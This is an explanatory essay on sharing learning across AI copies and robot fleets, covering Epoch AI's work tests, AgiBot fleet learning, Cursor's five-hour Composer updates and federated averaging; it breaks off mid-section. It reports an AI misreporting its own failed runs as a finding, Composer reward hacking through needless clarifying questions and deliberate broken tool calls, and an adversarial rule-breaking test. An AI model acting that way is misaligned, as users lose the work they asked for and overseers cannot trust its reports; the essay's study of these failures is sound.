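A copy of a model is only as good as the original, and models that do very well on benchmarks can still fall short at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

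In *We tried to automate Epoch*, which covers an earlier round with slightly older models, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each piece of work by hand against a list of things they would expect from an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and given many examples, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart.

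These results may somewhat understate the models' abilities. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the earlier round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the models got no credit for it. A small research organisation's work is also a narrow sample of what experts do.

Copying a model copies its faults along with its skills. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A thousand instances of GPT-6 Astra might well repeat this mistake, and another instance used as the checker might well miss it, whereas a thousand human researchers would make many different mistakes and some of them would notice this one.

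Someone therefore has to check the work, which raises the cost of another expert. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging costs $50 to $100 for a software engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5. If an engineer then spends half an hour checking the result, that adds $25 to $50, more than the model cost. A thousand such tasks would take 500 hours of checking, however many copies did the debugging.

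OpenAI's mathematicians avoided this problem by having GPT-6 Astra spend 17 hours translating the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They needed only one correct proof, no matter how many of the agents had made mistakes. No program can check a discharge letter that way, so a doctor still has to read each one.

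## Pooling robot experience: 96 robots and one shared policy

Robots can also share what they learn on the job. In fleet learning, they all contribute experience to one shared policy, the learned rule a robot uses to choose its next movement.

In October 2026 researchers from Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI reported pooling the experience of up to 96 robots to train one shared policy. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues call the approach Collective Experience Learning in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026). Their largest fleet spent a day packing phones into boxes, and the shared policy's success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

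### Actors and learners

The basic design, called an actor–learner system, predates these robots. Many copies of a policy (the actors) work in parallel and send records of what happened to a central program (the learner), which trains on all the records and sends out new weights. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) names A3C and IMPALA among the pioneers of this design. Those systems learned in simulations such as computer games, where they could start again after a mistake with no harm done.

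Actors that work at their own pace are usually a little out of date. While an actor finishes a game, the learner changes the weights, so the actor's reports come from an older policy than the one in training. IMPALA corrected for this difference.

Google's grasping robots of 2016 were an early example of physical robots gathering experience in parallel. Later systems handled several tasks, with robots working at their own pace and sharing one central learner. According to *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), these systems mostly learned short movements, largely from scratch. Recent fleets start from a model that can already do a wide range of tasks and use practice to make it reliable.

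### From a failed attempt to a better policy

The AgiBot G2 has two arms and three cameras. To pack a phone, it must put a manual, a cable, a charger, a phone case and the phone in a box, then close the lid. This takes two to three minutes, and an early mistake can ruin a later step.

Yu and colleagues started from π0, a vision-language-action model. Such a model takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction ("Pack the phone"), and outputs about a second of movement at a time. The researchers first fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations that human operators recorded by steering the robots by remote control. The fine-tuned model packed a phone successfully in only 1.7% of trials.

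Next, the robots tried the task themselves while operators watched and took over when something was going wrong. The policy then trained on the operators' corrections, a method called HG-DAgger. For phone packaging, the researchers collected 978 successful attempts this way, with people in control 58% of the time. That brought the success rate to 79.2%.

After this, nobody gave the robots demonstrations. Each robot attempted the task alone, and an operator marked the attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table. Movements from successful attempts went into a store shared by the whole fleet. The policy never imitated failed attempts, but the system used them to decide which successes to train on.

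Suppose the lid topples over as a robot tries to put it on. The system takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions, ending a third of a second before the recorded end of the attempt. It then searches every successful attempt in the store for the most similar stretch, which can be up to twice as long. It keeps the ten closest matches, which may come from ten different robots, and extends each by a second before and a second after, which can show what the successful robot did next.

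Each short movement in the store has a priority, w, which starts at 0.5. After each search, the system updates it to

0.88w + s,

where s is the share of the movement that lies inside one of the retrieved stretches. A movement entirely inside one goes from 0.5 to 1.44, while a movement that the search did not select drops to 0.44. Training picks movements in proportion to their priorities, so the first is now more than three times as likely to come up. If later failures happen elsewhere in the task, its priority fades again.

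The policy learns to reproduce the selected movements when given the matching images. It runs on cloud servers that the robots query throughout the task, so updating the fleet only requires loading new weights onto those servers, which happens every 500 training steps. The robots then make new mistakes, which lead to new searches.

### What the policy could do on robots it had never used

Yu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of five tasks and tested it on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. Each robot made 60 attempts at each task, for a total of 120 per task. Six human operators also did each task 20 times by remote control. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

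| Task | Robots in largest fleet | After demonstrations | After corrections | After fleet learning | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 16 | 35.8 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 65.0 | 85.8 | 98.3 | 82.5 |
| Phone charging | 16 | 15.8 | 60.0 | 97.5 | 71.7 |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 63.3 | 81.7 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 1.7 | 79.2 | 98.3 | 75.0 |

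On average, human corrections raised success from 36.3% to 81.0%, and fleet learning then raised it to 97.3%. Human corrections therefore produced most of the improvement, but fleet learning removed most of the remaining failures. This matters a lot in practice, because a robot that spoils one box in five is of little use to a factory. In flower arrangement, where there was almost nothing left to gain, fleet learning added one success in 120 attempts.

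The policies beat the human average on every task, but the operators worked by remote control, which is much clumsier than using one's own hands. Their success rates also varied widely. In phone packaging, one operator succeeded 5 times out of 20 and two succeeded 19 times, which is close to the policy's rate.

### More robots, with the same time for each

To measure the effect of fleet size, Yu and colleagues repeated the training with fewer robots, keeping the collection time per robot the same. In phone packaging, the success rate was 86.7% with 16 robots, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. Going from 16 to 32 robots removed 7 failures in 120 trials, and it took another 64 robots to remove 7 more. The difference between 64 and 96 robots is only four trials, which could easily be chance.

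Small fleets made the policy worse. The success rate in phone packaging fell from 79.2% to 50.8% with four robots and to 70.8% with eight. With the smallest fleet, the success rate fell in all five tasks, although in flower arrangement and clothes folding the drop amounted to only two or three trials. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet's successes may not cover enough of the situations in which the policy fails.

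Training on human corrections from a single robot could do even more damage. In stool assembly, it cut success on the test robots from 63.3% to 1.7%, perhaps because the policy adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Corrections from four robots raised success to 80.0%, but corrections from 16 brought it back to 63.3%. The researchers suspect that people could not supervise 16 robots well. Fleet learning without corrections kept improving as robots were added, which is its main attraction for a company with many robots.

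The experiment doesn't separate the effect of using more robots from the effect of collecting more data. The 96 robots collected about 660 robot-hours in one day, so they had both more variety and more data than the smaller fleets. Eight robots working for twelve days would collect a similar amount. If they reached the same success rate, the large fleet's only advantage would be speed, as in Hinton's example of a thousand agents. If they didn't, the policy would be learning something from the differences between robots and their surroundings that it couldn't learn from one robot practising longer.

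### Why pooling successes was not enough

The simplest way to pool experience is to train on all the fleet's successes equally. When Yu and colleagues tried this with 16 robots packing phones, the success rate fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. With the search for relevant successes switched on, it rose to 86.7%.

A short proof in the paper suggests why the search helps. It treats a task as a series of stages, where φ is the robot's chance of failing a stage it has reached. Under the proof's assumptions, the benefit of training on a successful example from that stage is proportional to φ². An example from a stage that fails 20% of the time is then (0.20/0.05)² = 16 times as useful as one from a stage that fails 5% of the time. Searching from failures directs training towards the stages where examples help most.

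The same proof implies that training equally on all successes should still help a little, but in the experiment it did harm. The proof covers only one very small training step on successes from the current policy. A real run takes many steps and reuses successes from older versions of the policy, so the proof is at best a partial explanation of the results.

Other settings mattered nearly as much. Without the extra second on either side of each match, success was 57.5%. Sending out new weights every 500 training steps gave 86.7%, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500. Changing the 0.88 in the priority formula to 0.8 gave 70.8%, and changing it to 0.95 gave 82.5%. Four of the six altered versions left the policy worse than it was before the fleet practised. Anyone who applies the method to a different robot or task may have to find good settings again, and a bad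 choice could waste a day of the fleet's work.

### A fault every 22 minutes

During the 96-robot run, Yu and colleagues recorded 30 incidents on 22 robots, including network interruptions, computers that ran out of memory and faulty joints. Some affected several robots at once, so the 30 incidents came from 19 separate events, an average of one every 22 minutes. The fleet lost 8.3 of its 660 robot-hours, or 1.3%, to these incidents.

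The loss stayed small because the system restarted only the affected robot's software and let the others continue. But if a robot's program crashes just after sending an image, the reply may reach the new program that replaces it, and the robot would then move based on an outdated image. To prevent this, the system labels every message with the program that sent it, and the new program discards replies meant for the old one.

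Letting each robot work at its own pace saved far more time than the quick restarts did. Using the day's records, the researchers calculated that the fleet would have collected only 33% as many attempts if every policy update had waited for one finished attempt from each robot. It would have collected 86% as many if all the robots had stopped for five minutes after each fault.

Excluding the lunch break, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any one time. About one of the 31 idle robots was stopped by a fault, and most of the others were presumably waiting for someone to reset the table. The fleet made 9,834 attempts that day, and people had to judge the outcomes and put the phones, cables and boxes back. A larger fleet therefore still needs more people to reset the tables, even though it no longer needs more people to demonstrate the task.

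### Learning from the failed movements themselves

A failed attempt usually contains many good movements, but Collective Experience Learning doesn't train on any of them. *π*0.6* (2025), by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, describes a method called RECAP that does. The company also developed π0.

RECAP trains a second network, the value function, to predict from the scene how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. Suppose it predicts 100 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30. The robot has used 50 steps to get 70 steps closer, so its movements during those steps have an advantage of +20. If the robot drops the cup instead, the predicted number jumps and the advantage is negative.

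The system then labels each movement as positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. Human corrections always count as positive. The policy trains on all the movements, with the label as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, the system sets the label to "positive", and the policy produces the kind of movement that had that label in training.

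On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One policy made espresso for 13 hours straight. After each round of practice, Amin and colleagues restart training from the original pre-trained model, using all the data collected so far, because they found this helps avoid drift over several rounds.

Yu and colleagues also tried RECAP on their own tasks, and it reached only 75.0% in phone packaging. But they trained it for one round with 458 new attempts, while the 96-robot fleet made 9,834, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method learns more from the same experience.

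RLT, a method for a single robot, reached 85.0% in phone packaging after about 40 attempts in which a person supplied roughly 40% of the movements. Sixteen robots without human corrections reached 86.7%. A little expert help can apparently replace a lot of unsupervised practice, so the better choice depends on whether a company is shorter on skilled operators or robots.

### One policy for several tasks

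A household robot would need to fold clothes and pack boxes with the same policy, and two earlier AgiBot projects trained for this. In January 2026 Pan and colleagues introduced SOP (Scalable Online Post-training). Four robots restocked grocery shelves, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes, and data from all ten trained a single policy. Operators stepped in when a robot was about to fail. After three hours, the policy succeeded between 94% and 98% of the time, depending on the task.

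The paper's abstract describes the benefit of extra robots as near-linear, which would mean that twice as many robots learn about twice as fast. The test behind this measured how long fleets of one, two and four robots took to reach 80% success on the grocery tasks. One robot took 173.6 minutes, two took 126.5 and four took 71.7. Four robots were thus 2.4 times as fast as one, while a linear speed-up would have cut the time to about 43 minutes. The four robots also needed more practice in total, at 287 robot-minutes, 65% more than the single robot.

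SOP provides better evidence for the value of a policy's own experience. Pan and colleagues started with a model trained on half of the usual data. Adding 80 hours of human demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. On-policy data comes from the same version of the model that is being trained, so it includes that model's own mistakes, which people recording demonstrations can't foresee.

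Learning While Deploying followed in May 2026 and used 16 robots on eight tasks. Four were grocery tasks. The others, such as brewing Gongfu tea and mixing a cocktail, usually take three to five minutes and five to eight steps. Like RECAP, the method trains on failures as well as successes. According to AGIBOT's own account, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), tea was chosen because a failure late in the process may come from a poor grasp much earlier. The method can trace such a failure back to the grasp because it estimates the value of each movement from the outcomes that followed.

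Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, but this figure combines two kinds of score. The grocery score is the share of attempts that succeeded. For the long tasks, assessors scored each step separately and gave half a point for a step that needed a second try, and the average was 91%. A robot that succeeded at each step 91% of the time, independently of the other steps, would complete a six-step task without a mistake only 57% of the time. The 95% is therefore not comparable with the 98.3% for phone packaging, where one missing item made the whole attempt a failure.

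The fleet's live practice also accounts for only part of the improvement. Fine-tuning on demonstrations gave an average score of 76%. Training on 652 hours of stored data, which included failures and earlier robots' attempts, raised it to 88%. Four hours of practice by the fleet, or about 60 robot-hours, then added the last seven points. The long tasks gained the most from this practice, rising from 79% to 91%.

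The system shared experience quickly. Typically, a finished attempt became available to the learner after 41 seconds, and a new version of the policy reached a robot 38 seconds after its release. Bostrom's imagined programs, by comparison, synchronised once an hour. But a single attempt changes the policy very little, and the new weights don't give a robot a record of what happened to another robot, as a shared database would.

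### Robots of one model, in the care of people

All three fleets consisted of AgiBot robots, and AgiBot staff took part in each study. Each fleet used a single model of robot. Robots of the same model still differ slightly in calibration and hardware, and during the 96-robot run some robots succeeded in most of their attempts while others failed in most of theirs. The good results on two unfamiliar robots show that the policy works despite small differences between robots, but not that it would work on a robot with longer arms or a different gripper.

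The fleets also relied on a central learner with fast connections. Each phone-packaging attempt produced about 1.6 gigabytes of data, so the day's 9,834 attempts came to roughly 15 terabytes. Yu and colleagues had a dedicated link of 30 gigabits per second to six cloud servers with 48 accelerators. Robots in people's homes would have much less bandwidth.

SOP and Learning While Deploying both mix old data into the training, which helps the policy keep earlier skills while it learns new ones. SOP gives each kind of task an equal share of the training and draws between 20% and 80% of that share from new experience, depending on how large the policy's recent errors are on new and old data. Learning While Deploying uses about equal amounts of old and new data. Collective Experience Learning trains only on a store of the fleet's own recent successes, and the oldest drop out as new ones arrive.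 This may work because each policy has only one task, and nobody tested whether the policy trained to pack phones could still fold a shirt.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to driverless cars. A car company could run the same kind of test by training policies on data from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cars, with equal hours per car, and trying each policy on cars that had supplied no data. The total distance a fleet has driven isn't enough evidence, because a policy may improve for other reasons as the distance grows. Failures are also much more serious on the road. The phone packer began by failing one attempt in five, and each failure took up a few minutes of somebody's time. A car can't learn by crashing anywhere near that often, so it would have to learn from near misses, simulations and moments when a human driver took over.

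## Learning from every user: Cursor's five-hour update cycle

AgiBot's robots needed staff to judge every attempt. Users of a popular software product do this for free when they keep what they like and delete or complain about the rest. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its models on these reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor can release an improved version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours.

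### 400 million chances to suggest something

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key.

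Wrong suggestions are distracting, so Tab also has to learn when to suggest nothing. One solution is a separate filter. The programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, scored each situation on 11 features and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself with reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

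0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward makes a suggestion only when it is more than 25% likely to be right.

The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost all of the improvement came from showing them fewer bad ones.

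### From a user's reaction to new weights

Composer does larger jobs than Tab. It reads files, edits code and runs commands at a user's request. Cursor offers it through Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

Each cycle starts with a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, that is already in use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it and converts the users' responses into rewards. A training program then calculates and applies changes to all the weights. Cursor runs a set of tests on the new checkpoint, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the new checkpoint does not do significantly worse than the old one, Cursor releases it to users and the cycle starts again.

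Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding sessions, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A model can also sometimes work out that its environment is fake, Cursor's Federico Cassano said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

Sending an update takes less data than sending a whole model. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later version with 1.04 trillion weights. During its simulated training, Cursor sent only the differences between successive versions to the servers running the model. Each update changed the weights so little that the differences compressed to a few gigabytes, while the full weights would take about a terabyte at one byte each.

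### Why the data must be fresh and plentiful

Tab's training uses a method called policy gradient. It estimates how to change the weights by averaging, over many examples,

R × ∇log π(a | s),

where s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, π(a | s) is the probability that the model would do it, and R is the reward. The second factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. A positive reward moves them that way, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

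The average is correct only if the actions come from the version the program is training. Suppose Tab keeps suggesting a comment above every function, users reject these comments, and an update then makes Tab suggest them only rarely. The old records still contain thousands of those rejections, so training on them again would further discourage something Tab has almost stopped doing. The records also contain no reactions to what Tab now suggests instead.

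Cursor therefore has to release each version to find out how to improve it. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Composer's five-hour cycle keeps its data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor also needs a lot of data per update, because users' reactions are a noisy guide to quality. A programmer may delete a good edit after a change of plan, or keep a bad one that nobody has checked. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. So the method is poor at passing on a single lesson. If one doctor told one instance to write doses in milligrams, that correction would barely affect an update averaged over so many examples.

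### How much Composer improved

Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions and compare the results. For Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%.

These improvements are modest. Jackson and colleagues give no starting values, but if the changes are relative and 80 of every 100 edits had stayed before, about 82 would stay afterwards. Dissatisfied follow-ups would fall from, say, 10 in every 100 to about 9.7, and a 30-second wait would fall to 27 seconds. The shorter wait is probably the only change a user might notice.

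The first change is small but could still be real. With the same assumed 80%, a test would need roughly 7,700 independent edits in each group to detect it reliably, and Cursor has far more than that. The change could also matter if every few cycles brought another gain of this size, but Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles produced these results or whether later cycles added as much.

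Conventional training seems to have contributed more than the five-hour updates. Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% on CursorBench, and Composer 2 scored 61.3% after further training on code and extensive practice in simulated sessions. That gain is much larger than the gain in the share of edits users kept, though the two are different measures.

The share of edits that users keep is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. An agent could raise that share by making only safe edits and leaving the difficult ones to the user.

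### Two ways to avoid a bad score

At one point, Composer learned to avoid difficult or risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so when it asked a question instead, there was no code to penalise. Some questions are useful, since a vague request can lead an agent to change the wrong thing, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking. Without intervention, the share of responses that contained edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor's staff caught the problem by monitoring that share, and changed the reward.

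Tab's reward has the same property, because showing nothing earns 0 and a bad suggestion earns less than 0. Cursor intended this for Tab. A programmer loses very little when Tab doesn't complete a line, but a user who asks Composer for a feature wants it written.

An earlier failure involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken call. Suppose a kept edit scores +1 and a rejected one scores −1. On a task where Composer succeeds 20% of the time, a proper attempt averages −0.6, so training makes proper attempts less likely. A discarded broken call gets no penalty, so broken calls become more likely as proper attempts become less likely. Composer ended up making broken calls on tasks where it would probably have failed. Jackson and colleagues call this deliberate, although the reward arithmetic is enough to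 explain it. They fixed it by counting broken calls as bad examples.

Both are cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Suppose Composer asks a needless question in 2% of tasks, and an update raises this to 4%. With pooled training, every Auto user outside a test group then gets the same checkpoint, so the higher rate also affects people whose conversations played no part in the update. These users' responses supply the data for the next update, which may raise the rate again.

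The correction spreads just as quickly, which is an advantage over a model that stays in use for months. Jackson and colleagues also argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because a simulated cheat produces a higher score, while real users object when they don't get what they need. But users can only object to faults they can see. If Composer wrote code that ran well but had a security hole, users might keep it, and training would reward the fault.

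### Writing the lesson down before training on it

Other researchers have tried to get more out of each interaction than a single reward score. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a method that needs no rewards. The model writes notes on what it has learned, and training then moves their content into the weights.

They tested it on two simple games whose rules the models had to discover. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. After each attempt, the model read the record and added one or two general lessons, such as a likely rule or a strategy, to a list.

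The next stage uses two copies of the model. The "teacher" has the notes in its context window and the "student" doesn't. The student chooses its moves, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's by reducing

Σ p(w) log[p(w)/q(w)],

where the sum runs over possible next words w, and p and q are the student's and teacher's probabilities. Suppose the student gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, but "left" leads to a hole, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The sum is then 0.51, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. The student ends up playing roughly as if it had read the notes.

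The table shows the percentage of games that the models won after one round of this, with a different small model for each game.

| Game | No experience | Notes in context | Notes trained into weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 7.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Frozen Lake | 7.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |

The notes were essential. When Dong and colleagues trained the Sokoban model on raw records of its games instead, it won only 7.8%. Notes from a larger model also helped less than a model's own. The Frozen Lake model, which has 1.7 billion weights, reached 31.1% with its own notes but only 22.7% with notes from a model with 4 billion. The larger model's strategies may have been too hard for it to follow. Writing down a strong model's lessons may therefore not be enough to pass them on to weaker ones.

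More rounds improved the results further, and the student mostly kept its ability to follow unrelated instructions. But these were small models, and one still lost over two thirds of its games on a nine-square board. The model also wrote its notes without access to the correct answers, so mistaken rules could end up in the weights along with good ones.

### Learning from a hundred conversations

Cursor can discard old data because new data arrives constantly. A hospital with a hundred relevant cases would have to use each one repeatedly. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", describes a system built for this situation. The system stores an agent's recent conversations, trains an adapter on random selections from them, and loads the new adapter into the running model. Each conversation stays in the store for a limited number of updates.

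In the test, an eight-billion-weight model had to obey a set of complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. The untrained defender obeyed the rules 27.2% of the time. After training on 100 scenarios, it obeyed them 75.2% of the time. Putting examples from earlier scenarios in its context window instead gave 24.1%, no better than leaving it untrained. On scenarios the defender had not yet seen, the averages were 61.2% with training and 28.3% with examples in context.

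The best version used text feedback to create a better-informed teacher, as Dong and colleagues' method does. Two methods that learned from scores alone reached 49.0% and 43.9%. One of them improved when each conversation was reused for up to 25 updates, but its training collapsed at a limit of 50 because the data had become too old. The text-feedback version did not collapse at 50, which suggests that richer feedback can partly make up for older data.

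An automatic checker scored every conversation in the experiment, but a hospital would rarely have such a checker. All the conversations also came from a single stream. The experiment therefore shows that a deployed model can learn quickly from its own experience, but not what happens when thousands of users want different things.

### Whose data goes into the weights

Users who don't want Cursor to train on their work can use its Privacy Mode. When the mode is off, the company may use their code, prompts and editor actions to train its models, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. In a copy of the policy that ConductAtlas captured in September 2026, Cursor promises not to train on customer data when the mode is on. Business and enterprise accounts have it on by default, according to *Cursor*, guidance from the British environment department, Defra.

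Cursor's training data therefore comes disproportionately from individuals, whose projects and habits may differ from those of large companies. A company with Privacy Mode on can still use the resulting model and benefit from other people's feedback, but its own staff's complaints don't help correct the model.

Removing data from a trained model is also harder than deleting a note from a shared file, because training spreads the data's influence across the weights. JetBrains, which makes competing programming tools, tells users that it may keep using a model after deleting the data that trained it. The company holding the data can change owners too. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports on an internal inquiry around the time SpaceX was buying Cursor. The inquiry doesn't prove that any data was misused, but it shows why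 customers care where their data can go.

### When the verdict comes late

Most of Composer's tasks are short, so it gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Longer tasks are harder to learn from. If an agent works for ten hours before the user sees the result, two newer versions may already be in use, so the feedback applies to an old one. The delay could be much longer for a discharge letter. A doctor might learn a month later that a patient had misunderstood it, and a five-hour cycle would have produced 144 new versions by then.

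Late feedback has the advantage that the user judges finished work rather than a fragment. But a single judgment on hundreds of steps doesn't identify the step that went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and carries on successfully. The mistake barely affects the final reward. A person or program first has to find the error. In simulated training, Cursor then inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to respond there without the hint as it would with it.

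### Testing 1,750 versions a year

A new version every five hours would mean about 1,750 a year. Cursor's automatic tests can run on each one. The technical report for Composer 2 describes tests for following instructions, handling interruptions and leaving code alone when the user has only asked a question. Outside experts who need several weeks for a safety review could cover only a few of these versions.

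Comparing each version only with its predecessor could also miss a gradual decline. If every update made a model 0.1 points worse at refusing dangerous requests, each change might be too small to detect, but a hundred updates would add up to 10 points. Developers can avoid missing the decline by also comparing new versions with a fixed older one, which they can keep ready in case they need to go back to it.

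The tests also have to stay out of the training data, which is difficult when both come from real work. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training data for that model, a joint project with SpaceX's AI division, accidentally included an old snapshot of Cursor's own code. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

Named releases leave more time for such checks. Grok 4.7, for example, came with a model card that covers its safeguard tests, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. When Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote about Tab, they said most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and gave users a new model every few months. They did not name Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so their remark is only weak evidence of what those companies do.

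Cursor may have moved towards named releases. Grok 4.5 learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents, but users received the result as one new model. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). That month Cursor still advertised several improved Composer checkpoints a day. By November the model menu on Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* page included Grok but no longer included Composer. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build in early December. It is unclear whether the five-hour updates have continued.

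## Averaging separately trained copies: from phone keyboards to distant data centres

Cursor collects its users' code and reactions on its own servers and trains one model on all of them. Few people would want a company to do the same with everything they type on their phones, including passwords and private messages. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, instead uses federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Each phone trains its own copy of a small model, and only the new weights leave the phone. Google DeepMind has since adapted the method to train language models in data centres that are far apart.

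### One round on the phones

A model that predicts the next word is easy to train this way because the user's typing supplies the right answers. If the model predicts "home" after "I'm on my way" and the user types "back", the phone has a training example.

Training runs in rounds. A server picks some phones at random and sends them the current weights, w. Each phone trains its copy on its own data, which may take many steps, and sends the resulting weights back. The server then averages them, counting phones with more data more heavily:

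new w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K)/n.

Here wₖ is the set of weights from phone k, nₖ is the number of examples on that phone, and n is the total. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50. A phone with 300 examples raises it to 0.54, and a phone with 100 examples lowers it to 0.48. The new shared value is (300 × 0.54 + 100 × 0.48)/400 = 0.525.

If each phone takes only one step, using all its data, then wₖ = w − ηgₖ, and the average becomes

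w − η(n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + … + n_K g_K)/n.

When the phones have equal amounts of data, this is exactly Hinton's formula for copies that exchange gradients after every step. Engineers call that data-parallel training, the usual way to train a large model on many chips. Federated averaging differs only in letting the copies take several steps between exchanges.

The extra steps matter because phones have slow connections and usually take part only while charging and on free wi-fi. McMahan and colleagues tested the method on 10 million social media posts, treating each of more than 500,000 authors as a separate phone. The model took 820 rounds to predict 10.5% of next words correctly with one step per round, but only 35 rounds with more local training.

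Gboard was one of the first big products to use the method. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes training Gboard's search suggestions this way and reports that the keyboard had over a billion installs that year. For next-word prediction, *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Kiddon, Beaufays and Eichner, 2018) found that the federated model did better than one trained on a server. The paper attributes this to better data, because people write differently in messages than on public web pages, and the phones hold the messages.

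### What the weights give away

Keeping typed text on the phone doesn't fully protect it, because the weights that leave the phone depend on what the user typed. McMahan and colleagues themselves pointed out that in a very simple model with separate weights for each word, the gradient is non-zero only for words the user has entered. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed that the problem also affects Gboard's next-word model, by recovering the typed words with high accuracy and largely reconstructing the sentences. Adding noise on the phone didn't prevent this.

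*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes two stronger protections that Google has added to the keyboard. The first, secure aggregation, lets the server see only the sum of many phones' updates. In a simple version, two phones agree on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update looks like noise on its own, but the random number cancels out when the server adds the updates together.

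The second, differential privacy, limits how much one person's data can affect the model and adds noise to hide the remaining effect. This also limits what the phones can learn from one another, because the shared model can't easily pick up something useful that only one user has discovered.

### How copies drift apart

The longer the copies train alone, the further apart they drift. Consider a model with a single weight, w, and two copies with different data. Copy A's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is ½w², which is lowest at w = 0. Copy B's loss is 2(w − 10)², which is lowest at w = 10. A shared model should minimise the sum,

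½w² + 2(w − 10)².

The slope of this sum is w + 4(w − 10), or 5w − 40, so the minimum is at w = 8. The joint loss there is 32 + 8 = 40.

If both copies train to completion, A settles at 0 and B at 10. Their average is 5, and the joint loss rises to 12.5 + 50 = 62.5. The best compromise is closer to 10 because B's loss rises four times as steeply as A's when w moves away from its minimum. Copies that average after every step end up at 8 because their gradients reflect this difference in steepness, which the final weights don't record.

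Repeating the process doesn't solve the problem if the copies always train too long between averages. The table shows where the shared weight settles after many rounds, with a step size of 0.1.

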